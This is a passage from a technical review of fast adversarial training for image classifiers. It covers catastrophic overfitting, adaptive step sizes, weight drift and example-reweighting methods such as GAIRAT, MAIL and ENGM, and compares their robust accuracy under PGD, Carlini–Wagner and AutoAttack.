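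The usual explanation concerns local linearity. If the loss is nearly linear in the input within the perturbation budget, one gradient step finds almost the worst perturbation. If the loss is strongly curved, the network can lower it at the point the step reaches and leave it high elsewhere. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 1 at the clean image, 3 halfway to the boundary and 0.5 at the boundary. FGSM steps directly to the boundary, where the loss is 0.5, while PGD with smaller steps can find the peak. *Adaptive perturbation adversarial training* (2021) summarises the argument by saying that one-step and many-step perturbations need to agree, and that their agreement depends on local linearity.

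One remedy, proposed by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), is to start the attack at a random point in the budget, take a step of 1.25ε, and clip the result to the budget. The randomness itself matters little. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that at ε = 8/255 the random start and clipping shorten the typical perturbation to the equivalent of 7/255 per pixel. They obtained the same robustness using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness.

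A shorter step gives up part of the budget, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also looked for a remedy that keeps the full step. Their regulariser penalises

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is a random perturbation within the budget. The penalty is zero when both input gradients point the same way, as they would for a linear loss. It requires differentiating through the input gradient, which makes training slower.

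### Examples with large input gradients

Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, asked whether some examples are more likely than others to cause the collapse. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs using random-start FGSM with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 10/255. They ranked the images by the average norm of the loss's input gradient at the random starting points. Training did not collapse in this run, so the ranking is not a by-product of collapse.

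They then trained new networks on the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the smallest gradients, and others on the same percentages of images with the largest gradients. Every network received the same number of updates, and the classes stayed nearly balanced. At a step size of 10/255, none of the networks collapsed. As the step size grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first, and those trained on small-gradient images were less likely to collapse.

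The loss surfaces are consistent with this result. With the full dataset and a step of 14/255, the surface around the tenth of images with the largest gradients became distorted first, and its highest loss was in the middle of the perturbation budget. The surface around the tenth with the smallest gradients was less distorted.

Comparing subsets of equal size removes the most obvious effect of training-set size. But training on a 20% subset for the usual number of updates shows the model each image five times as often as training on the full dataset does. Large-gradient images could be especially harmful when repeated this often, but less so in a normal run.

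The ranking also mixes confidence with sensitivity, because the loss's input gradient contains the factor 1−p. The experiment therefore shows that uncertain or sensitive images make one-step training more fragile, but not which property matters. Testing Cheng and colleagues' claim about the logit gradient would require a ranking that removes this factor.

### Smaller attack steps for large gradients

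Instead of removing images with large gradients, Huang and colleagues attack them with smaller steps. Their method, ATAS (adversarial training with adaptive step size), keeps a running average v of the squared length of each image's input gradient:

v ← βv + (1−β)‖∇ₓL‖²

step size = γ / (c + √v)

They set β = 0.5 and, for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, c = 0.01, and choose γ so that γ/c = 16/255. The step is therefore 16/255 for an image with no gradient, 8/255 when √v = 0.01, and 4/255 when √v = 0.03. The attack still moves every pixel by the sign of its derivative and clips the result to the budget. The rule adds almost no computation, since the attack already computes the gradient.

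On a wide ResNet, adding the rule to random-start FGSM prevented the collapse even though the average step was 10.8/255, compared with 8/255 for the fixed step. Clipping shortens large steps, so a larger average step does not guarantee larger perturbations. If steps stay below 16/255, however, the rule gives a root-mean-square perturbation of at least about 7.0/255 per pixel, compared with 6.5/255 for the fixed step. A weaker average attack therefore does not explain the improvement, which must depend on how the rule varies attack strength across images and over time.

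The full method also starts each attack from the image's perturbation in the previous epoch, as the earlier method ATTA does. ATAS and ATTA differ only in the step size, so comparing them shows the effect of the new step-size rule. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with ε = 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Random-start FGSM | ATTA | ATAS | Ten-step PGD |
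|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 42.95% | 42.51% | 45.38% | 45.97% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.00% | 46.84% | 48.72% | 51.27% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 19.73% | 21.03% | 22.62% | 23.04% |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.00% | 24.42% | 25.03% | 27.11% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 43.58% | 45.00% | 46.01% | not run |

Adaptive steps raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.9 points over ATTA. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, training took 0.30 hours, compared with 1.23 hours for PGD. ATTA did not collapse in any of these settings, so these gains reflect the quality of the attack more than protection from collapse. The evidence that adaptive steps protect against collapse comes from the wide ResNet test and the subsets.

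Smaller steps change the attack far more than they change an example's influence. In the linear calculation, halving the shift from 2 to 1 reduces a boundary example's factor only from 0.88 to 0.73, so the example keeps most of its influence. The success of ATAS supports the idea that some images need gentler one-step attacks, for instance because their loss is more curved, but it is weak evidence that those images cause the collapse by dominating the updates. Halving the images' weight in the loss while leaving the attack unchanged could separate these explanations.

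Huang and colleagues also claim to prove that ATAS converges faster than ATTA. They compare upper limits on the error that remains after T updates. For long runs, the limits differ in one term, and dividing ATTA's term by that of ATAS gives

(1−β)^(1/4) · (root mean square of the gradient lengths) / (their mean)

The paper mistakenly inverts the first factor and concludes that the ratio always exceeds 1. With β = 0.5, the correct factor is 0.84, so the limit for ATAS is lower only if the root mean square of the gradient lengths exceeds their mean by at least 19%. A dataset in which a tenth of the gradients are ten times as long as the rest meets this condition, and the full ratio is then 1.46. But a lower limit does not guarantee faster training, and the proof assumes a loss that is concave in the input, which a ReLU network with cross-entropy cannot have. The proof also analyses steps proportional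 to the raw gradient instead of its sign.

### Collapse as a drift of the weights

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) attributes catastrophic overfitting to drift in the weights, without singling out any examples. Pan trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, saving the weights and a running average of recent weights every 100 batches. Within one 100-batch interval, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

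Pan then evaluated the model at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, rerunning the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level. On the lines drawn after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% in relative terms. The model can therefore lose most of its robustness with little change in the training loss. This explains why training does not recover, but not why the weights move in that direction. Pan attributes the drift to gradient noise in some methods and to a persistent bias in plain FGSM training, and a small group of examples could cause either.

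Finer-grained measurements support the local-linearity explanation. The cosine between the directions of the one-step training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches, and robust accuracy collapsed only after this fall.

The collapse also affected some images earlier than others. Among 1,000 validation images, Pan tracked those that were initially robust, and 16% of these lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These images had smaller clean margins (a median of 1.02, against 1.62 for the rest), and images lost robustness in a similar order in a second training run (rank correlation 0.48). This resembles the finding that large-gradient images are affected first. But validation images never contribute to a parameter update, so failing early doesn't show that an image caused the collapse. The same caution applies to the distorted loss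 surfaces that Huang and colleagues reported, but not to their experiments with subsets.

Pan's remedy resumes training from the averaged weights when robust accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 percentage points below its best value. He tested this rule with a one-step method, which collapsed in two of four runs without the rule and in none of four with it. The runs with the rule averaged 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy.

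The rule intervened in only one of those runs, so the mean result across them is weak evidence of its effect. A comparison using that run's starting conditions is more informative. With a threshold of 8 points, the run finished at 50.61%. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, from an average that had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, regardless of robustness, gave 49.99%.

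The reset keeps every example in the training set and weakens the attack on none of them, so a collapse can be prevented without intervening on selected examples. However, the reset does not work in plain FGSM training, where the average also drifts and the same rule reached only 38.34%.

The cause of the collapse may also depend on the kind of attack. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) studies ℓ0 budgets, which limit how many pixels the attack may change rather than how much each may change. One-step training collapses here as well, and the network becomes more accurate on the perturbed training images than on the clean ones. The one-step attack selects substantially different pixels from those a stronger attack selects. The paper attributes this collapse mainly to perturbing the wrong pixels, and the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 collapses to perturbations of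 the wrong size. Training with several budgets at once helped somewhat. A rule like that of ATAS, which changes only the step size, would not correct a poor choice of pixels.

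## Experiments that change the weights on purpose

Removing an example sets its weight to zero, while explicit reweighting allows smaller changes. Some researchers give vulnerable examples more influence than the attack already gives them, and others limit the influence of the examples with the largest gradients. If a few dominant examples harm training, the first approach should make training worse and the second should improve it. Most of these experiments compare the accuracy of trained networks, so they are better evidence about robustness than about oscillation during training.

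### Weights from the number of attack steps

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit every attacked image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, runs up to K steps of PGD on each image and counts the steps κ that the network withstands before it misclassifies the image. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack has κ = 0, and one that survives the whole attack has κ = K. The weight is

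w = ½ · [1 + tanh(λ + 5(1 − 2κ/K))]

GAIRAT then divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the mini-batch. The constant λ shifts the point where the weight drops, and a very large λ restores equal weights.

In the main experiments, K is 10 and λ is 0. An image with κ = 3 then has a weight of ½(1 + tanh 2) = 0.98. The weight falls to 0.50 at κ = 5, 0.12 at κ = 6 and 0.000045 at κ = 10. In a batch of 128 with 28 images at κ = 3 and 100 at κ = 10, each of the 28 counts 4.6 times as much as in ordinary adversarial training, and each of the 100 counts about 1/4,700 as much.

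The step count is a crude measure of distance from the boundary. With a step of 0.007 and a budget of 0.031, a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit at the fifth step. For a linear classifier, PGD therefore succeeds within five steps or not at all, and every image gets a weight of either 0.000045 or at least 0.5. In that case, GAIRAT practically drops every image that the current network already classifies correctly under attack. This resembles the removal of small-loss examples by Yu and colleagues, which also prevented robust overfitting.

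Cross-entropy already favours uncertain examples, so the reason for giving them more weight is not obvious. Zhang and colleagues argue that adversarial training teaches the network to prevent large losses, which makes the loss a poorer guide to which examples matter. The linear calculation partly supports this, because the attack made the examples' factors more equal. But GAIRAT does far more than restore the lost imbalance, since its weights alone can differ by a factor of 22,000.

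GAIRAT's first results looked strong. On CIFAR-10, a wide ResNet trained with it reached 57.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best epoch, compared with 52.0% for plain PGD training. Clean accuracy fell only from 86.9% to 85.8%. By the last epoch, the lead under PGD had grown to 7.0 points because GAIRAT overfitted less.

A more thorough version of the same attack, with five random starts of 40 steps each, reduced the lead at the best epoch from 5.9 to 4.3 points. For a version of GAIRAT built on TRADES, the lead fell from 6.9 to 2.4 points. Part of the gain therefore depended on the strength of the attack.

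### Weights from predicted probabilities

MART, a method from 2020, uses the network's confidence p on the clean image instead of a step count. As Zhang and colleagues set it out, its loss is

margin loss on the attacked image + β · (1 − p) · (divergence between the clean and attacked predictions)

The margin loss is cross-entropy plus a term that penalises the most probable wrong class. MART leaves this loss unweighted and multiplies the divergence term by 1 − p, the same factor that cross-entropy produces in clean training. An image with p = 0.9 therefore has a weight of 0.1 on the divergence term, and a misclassified image with p = 0.3 has a weight of 0.7. When Zhang and colleagues replaced this factor with the GAIRAT weight, the results barely changed.

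Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, weight images by the difference between two probabilities:

PM = (probability of the true class) − (probability of the most likely wrong class)

They measure it on either the clean or the attacked image, and prefer the attacked one. The weight, before they rescale the batch to an average of 1, is

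w = 1 / (1 + exp(γ(PM − b)))

If the network gives an attacked image a 20% probability for the true class and 60% for the most likely wrong class, its PM is −0.4. In MAIL-AT, the version based on plain PGD training, γ is 10 and b is −0.5, so the image gets a weight of 0.27. An image with the two probabilities swapped has a PM of 0.4 and a weight of 0.00012. In MAIL-TRADES, γ is 2 and b is 0, and the same two images get weights of 0.69 and 0.31. Across the range of PM, weights can differ by a factor of about 3 million in MAIL-AT but only 7.4 in MAIL-TRADES.

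A probability margin avoids two weaknesses of the step count. The count has only eleven possible values when K is 10, so images that barely survive the attack get the same weight as images far from the boundary. The count also depends on the path the attack takes. Wang and colleagues show an image on which PGD stalled after about 14 steps and still failed after 50, while a version with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded at about the same point. GAIRAT would treat this vulnerable image as one of the safest.

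### Results under stronger attacks

The Carlini–Wagner attack used in these comparisons takes the same kind of steps as PGD but maximises the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. The table compares plain PGD training with GAIRAT for ResNet-18 at ε = 8/255.

| Evaluation | Training | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, CIFAR-10 | plain | 51.16% | 49.74% | 48.57% |
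| | GAIRAT | 56.29% | 45.77% | 32.57% |
| Wang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | plain | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| | GAIRAT | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, SVHN | plain | 55.97% | 52.90% | 47.84% |
| | GAIRAT | 62.96% | 47.17% | 38.74% |

GAIRAT gains 5 to 7 points under PGD and loses 9 to 16 under AutoAttack. Both papers share authors with the original GAIRAT paper, so they are not independent checks, but they are unlikely to be biased against the method. The size of the loss on larger networks is less certain. For a wide ResNet trained with GAIRAT, *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* reports 44.63% accuracy under both Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack, with identical standard deviations, which may be a misprint. Wang and colleagues found 45.57% under Carlini–Wagner and 40.30% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.38% and 48.46% for plain training.

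Zhang and colleagues had already reported in an appendix that robustness dropped to around 40% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. They blamed a mismatch between that attack and PGD training, and wrote that plain PGD training suffered the same drop. The later figures contradict this, because plain training has the same mismatch and still kept about 50% robustness in both CIFAR-10 evaluations. The weights must cause most of the difference.

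### How small weights can leave small margins

On CIFAR-10, *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* found that about four-fifths of the training images had GAIRAT weights below 0.2. Those images hardly affect the parameters unless the training attack begins to succeed on them, which raises their weights again. This feedback keeps the model just robust enough on those images to withstand ten steps of PGD, but does not add the extra margin needed against a stronger attack.

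GAIRAT gives an image with κ = 10 a weight close to exp(−10). By the earlier calculation for explicit weights, such an image contributes to the gradient late in training as if its margin were already 10 larger, so training does little to increase its actual margin.

Small logit margins can also make PGD look weaker than it should. With several classes, the input gradient of cross-entropy is

∇ₓL = sum over wrong classes j of pⱼ · ∇ₓ(zⱼ − z_y)

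If one wrong class has a probability of 0.40 and the others are near zero, the gradient points towards that class. If three wrong classes have probabilities of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15, the gradient combines three directions, and an attack that follows it may not reach any of the three boundaries within the budget. The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids this by using only the most probable wrong class.

Results from a fourth attack fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues ran APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy. GAIRAT's accuracy was 50.95% under this attack, still ahead of plain training at 47.70%, but fell to 39.86% under Carlini–Wagner. Improving the optimiser removed less than half of GAIRAT's lead, whereas changing the loss turned the lead into a deficit of almost 12 points. Wang and colleagues suspect obfuscated gradients, meaning gradients that mislead an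 attack although the network remains vulnerable. This could happen if the gradients were divided among several wrong classes.

### Milder weights

The probability margin repairs much of the damage, but this doesn't mean it improves on equal weights. The table gives the AutoAttack accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using three base methods with and without their weights.

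| Base method | No added weights | Weights from attack steps | Weights from probability margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 44.90% | 36.32% | 44.10% |
| MART | 48.40% | 46.00% | 47.20% |
| TRADES | 48.10% | 44.40% | 50.60% |

Five of the six weighted versions did worse than the base method. The exception, MAIL-TRADES, improved on TRADES by 2.5 points but lost 2.2 points of clean accuracy. On a wide ResNet, it gained only 0.5 points under AutoAttack and lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy. The first row's figure for attack steps differs from the 33.35% above because the paper reports two results for GAIRAT.

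MAIL-TRADES reweights images less strongly than MAIL-AT in two ways. Its weights vary much less, and they multiply only the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, so every image keeps its full clean loss. No experiment tests these two differences separately. Keeping the weights similar is not enough by itself to prevent a loss of accuracy, because accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues used the same γ and b with MART.

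A different reply comes from *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, which attacks each image with both PGD and Carlini–Wagner and weights the two results separately. This follows from its finding that the two attacks disagree about which images are most vulnerable. For the PGD version, the weight before normalisation is

w = 2 · √(1 − p′)

where p′ is the confidence after the attack. Images with p′ = 0.36 and p′ = 0.96 have weights of 1.6 and 0.4. The paper describes this as reweighting within each image instead of between images, but vulnerable images still have a larger total weight. The main change is that the weights fall much more slowly than GAIRAT's.

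The method also sets a floor of 0.1 on the sum of an image's weights. If the sum is lower, the remainder goes to an additional loss on the clean image or on both the clean and attacked versions. Under the formula, this happens only when p′ exceeds 0.9975, so the floor should seldom apply to images that are hard to defend. Yet removing it in the ablation lowered ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.60% to 47.80%, below the 48.57% of plain training. A variant that gave the remainder only to the PGD version reached 48.90%.

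Across the settings tested, this method improved accuracy by 1.9 to 3.8 points under PGD and by 0.8 to 2.6 points under Carlini–Wagner, the attacks it had trained on. The gains disappeared under AutoAttack, a stronger test, where the differences from plain training were +0.03 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, −0.08 with a wide ResNet and −0.19 on SVHN.

Zhang and colleagues report one AutoAttack result of their own, for a network trained with 500,000 additional images. It scored 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the method it modifies. But this version weights an image's PGD loss by ω and its Carlini–Wagner loss by 1 − ω. These weights always add up to 1, so the result tests a mixture of attacks rather than the effect of giving vulnerable images more influence.

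### Limiting the length of each gradient

Dabouei and colleagues take the opposite approach. Their optimiser, ENGM (example-normalised gradient descent with momentum), multiplies the parameter gradient gᵢ of each example by

wᵢ = min(α/‖gᵢ‖, 1)

No example can contribute a vector longer than α to the average the optimiser takes. With α = 5, a gradient of length 20 has a weight of 0.25 and contributes a vector of length 5, while a gradient of length 4 is unchanged.

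Measuring every gradient's length exactly is slow, so two faster versions estimate it from the input gradient:

‖gᵢ‖ ≈ γ₁‖∇ₓLᵢ‖ + γ₀

A-ENGM recalculates the two coefficients at intervals, for instance every 50 updates. N-ENGM sets γ₀ to zero and absorbs γ₁ into α, so it needs only one additional backward pass per batch. Both multiply each example's loss by its estimated weight. Their printed formula and pseudocode have "max" where the exact rule has "min". With max, the gradient of length 20 would have a weight of 1, while a gradient of length 1 would have a weight of 5. This would amplify short gradients and leave long ones unchanged, which is the reverse of the stated purpose, so "max" is probably a misprint.

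Dabouei and colleagues compared the optimisers using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Each accuracy is an average over three runs.

| Optimiser | Clean | 20-step PGD, best → last epoch | AutoAttack | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 84.70% | 50.87% → 44.15% | 46.77% | 0.60 |
| Clipping the batch average | 83.98% | 51.88% → 46.62% | 47.59% | 0.61 |
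| All gradients set to one length | 82.91% | 50.05% → 44.04% | 46.54% | 5.05 |
| N-ENGM | 84.36% | 52.19% → 48.79% | 48.06% | 0.75 |
| A-ENGM | 83.61% | 52.46% → 49.75% | 48.46% | 0.83 |
| ENGM | 83.44% | 53.04% → 52.76% | 49.24% | 5.06 |

ENGM gained 2.5 points under AutoAttack and almost eliminated the decline in accuracy between the best and last epochs. The size of the remaining decline is uncertain because the paper reports a relative decline of 3.9%, but the two accuracies it lists imply 0.5%. A decline of 3.9% would put last-epoch accuracy at about 51.0%, still far above the 44.2% of ordinary training.

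One control clipped the batch average, which shortens the whole update but leaves the relative influence of examples within the batch unchanged. This produced a third of ENGM's gain, so limiting individual examples seems to matter as well. Another control set every gradient to the same length and gave no benefit. It raises the influence of examples with short gradients as well as lowering that of examples with long ones. The results therefore favour limiting long gradients over equalising influence.

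ENGM probably shortens a large share of the gradients rather than just a few outliers. In ordinary adversarial training of the same network at this budget, the mean gradient length was about 10, twice the chosen α. The shortening is strongest when gradients grow after the learning-rate cut, so it acts partly like a further cut. Comparing ENGM with a run that has equally long updates but leaves the samples' relative weights unchanged would show how much of the benefit comes from this effect.

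The advantage of ENGM also grows with the perturbation budget. Without an attack, ordinary momentum worked slightly better. Averaged over datasets and training methods, ENGM's gain under AutoAttack was 2.2 points for ℓ∞ attacks and 1.2 for ℓ2 attacks, whose perturbations Dabouei and colleagues describe as about a third as long. The measured ratio of gradient variance to squared mean length fell as the budget grew, so greater inequality between examples is unlikely to explain the larger advantage. An overall increase in gradient length is a more plausible explanation.

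### The bias that clipping adds

Clipping changes which parameters count as a solution. At a minimum of the average loss, the examples' gradients add up to zero, but the clipped gradients usually don't. Suppose four examples each pull a parameter by +5 and a fifth pulls it by −20, so the total is zero. Clipping at α = 5 reduces the fifth pull to −5 and the total becomes +15, so training moves the parameter in the direction the four examples pull it.

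This bias is useful if the fifth image has the wrong label, but harmful if the image is difficult and typical of what the network must classify. The clipping rule treats both cases the same way because it depends only on the length of the gradient.

Dabouei and colleagues support the method with two theorems. The first bounds the variance of the clipped gradients by 4α², although the variance cannot exceed α² because no clipped gradient is longer than α. By the second, ENGM converges at a rate of O(α), independent of the variance of the original gradients, if the average loss is smooth. Kinks in the adversarial loss can violate this assumption.

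The second theorem does not imply that a smaller α brings training closer to a minimum, as a case with one parameter and two examples shows. Suppose that over some range one example's loss has a slope of 5 and the other's has a slope of −20. The average slope is −7.5, so ordinary gradient descent keeps moving. For any α up to 5, ENGM clips the slopes to α and −α, which cancel, so full-batch ENGM stops. The slope of the average loss is still −7.5 however small α is, so a bound that shrinks with α cannot hold for the true gradient in this case.

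Dabouei and colleagues found that very small values of α reduced both clean and robust accuracy, which they compare to the effect of training with a very small learning rate. Robust overfitting also fell, but this may be because a network that learns slowly has less opportunity to overfit.

### Weights that favour low-loss examples

Restraint can also turn into neglect of difficult images. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, multiply each attacked example's loss by a weight proportional to

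exp(−c · loss)

One method trains for probabilistic robustness, the chance that a random perturbation leaves the prediction correct. It creates training inputs by taking noisy gradient steps that raise the loss, with a penalty on distance from the original image. In the ideal version, the algorithm draws many perturbed copies of one image, and harmful perturbations turn up more often than they would under random noise, by a factor proportional to exp(c · loss). The weights cancel this excess exactly, leaving the average loss under random noise. In theory, the attack is therefore a way of sampling, not a means to worst-case robustness.

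The practical algorithm draws only one copy of each image and normalises the weights across the batch, so each image is weighted relative to the others. An exact calculation would also multiply each weight by the image's average of exp(c · loss) over random perturbations, which is large for vulnerable images. Nobody can calculate that average without a lot of compute, and leaving it out produces what Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir call catastrophic weight collapse, in which the easiest images receive nearly all the weight.

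The collapse occurs because cross-entropy is −ln p′, which makes the weight p′ raised to the power c. With c = 10, an image with p′ = 0.95 has an unnormalised weight of 0.60, and one with p′ = 0.05 has a weight of about 10⁻¹³. For two classes, the loss derivative multiplies the weight by 1 − p′, so the weighted pull is largest at p′ = c/(c + 1), or 0.91 here. Images that the network misclassifies under attack have almost no influence.

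To prevent this, the algorithm replaces c in the weights with a much smaller number (the paper suggests 0.001). The weights of the two images are then 0.99995 and 0.997, a difference of 0.3%. Weights this similar do not collapse, but they also have little effect on training. A large-batch analysis in the appendix confirms that, as this number approaches zero, the method becomes unweighted training on the same perturbed images.

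In the ablation, the weights nevertheless appear to have sizeable effects. On CIFAR-100 with a wide ResNet, adding them raised probabilistic robustness at the largest noise scale from 64.0% to 67.1%. With ResNet-18 on the same data, it fell from 59.83% to 59.78%. If the experiments used a value near 0.001, the weights were almost equal, and the larger effect more plausibly came from differences between training runs. The result tables don't report the spread between runs, so they can't confirm this.

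The same weights had mixed effects when added to PGD training. Accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose by 0.9 points in one of four settings and fell by 0.2 to 1.6 points in the others. With FGSM training, the weighted network reached 42.6% accuracy under the PGD attack in one setting where the unweighted network fell to zero. In the other three settings, both networks ended at or near zero. Catastrophic overfitting can vary between repeated runs, so one such result is weak evidence that the weights prevented it.

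The full method is also much less robust to worst-case attacks than PGD training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. Without the weights, its accuracy was 32.2%, which suggests that the different training attack caused the drop.

### Strengthening and restraint in the same experiment

GAIRAT and ENGM have not been compared on the same network and training schedule. In the closest experiment, Dabouei and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with MART, with clipping, and with both, against the same ℓ∞ attack. MART gives more weight to low-confidence images. The figures show accuracy under AutoAttack, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

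| Dataset | Plain PGD training | MART | ENGM | MART with ENGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.77% | 48.29% | 49.24% | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.45% | 27.18% | 26.60% | 29.30% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 6.92% | 10.08% | 8.54% | 12.99% |

Both methods improved on plain training, and combining them worked best on all three datasets. Giving low-confidence images more weight is therefore compatible with limiting the longest gradients. This may be because weighting by clean confidence and limiting by gradient length affect different images. Another possible reason is that clipping comes last, so it limits an image's influence on the update however large its weight in the loss.

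The match is slightly uncertain. The paper lists 200 epochs for these runs, but their CIFAR-10 figures for plain training and ENGM are identical to those in the optimiser comparison, which lists 120.

A larger problem is that MART adds a margin loss and a divergence term as well as example weights. TRADES has a divergence term but no example weights, and in the same experiments it scored 47.85%, 26.93% and 10.95%. MART scored 0.4 and 0.3 points higher in the first two comparisons and 0.9 points lower in the third. Most of MART's improvement over plain training could therefore come from the divergence term. Testing MART with the factor 1 − p replaced by its average would isolate the effect of the weights.

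In more recent tests by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, who were not involved in developing MART, its effect depended on the network. They measured accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack but did not report AutoAttack accuracy. Compared with plain PGD training, MART raised accuracy with ResNet-18 from 44.9% to 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 21.2% to 23.5% on CIFAR-100. With a wide ResNet, it lowered accuracy from 44.3% to 42.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 22.0% to 21.2% on CIFAR-100, and clean accuracy fell by about 7 points on both datasets.
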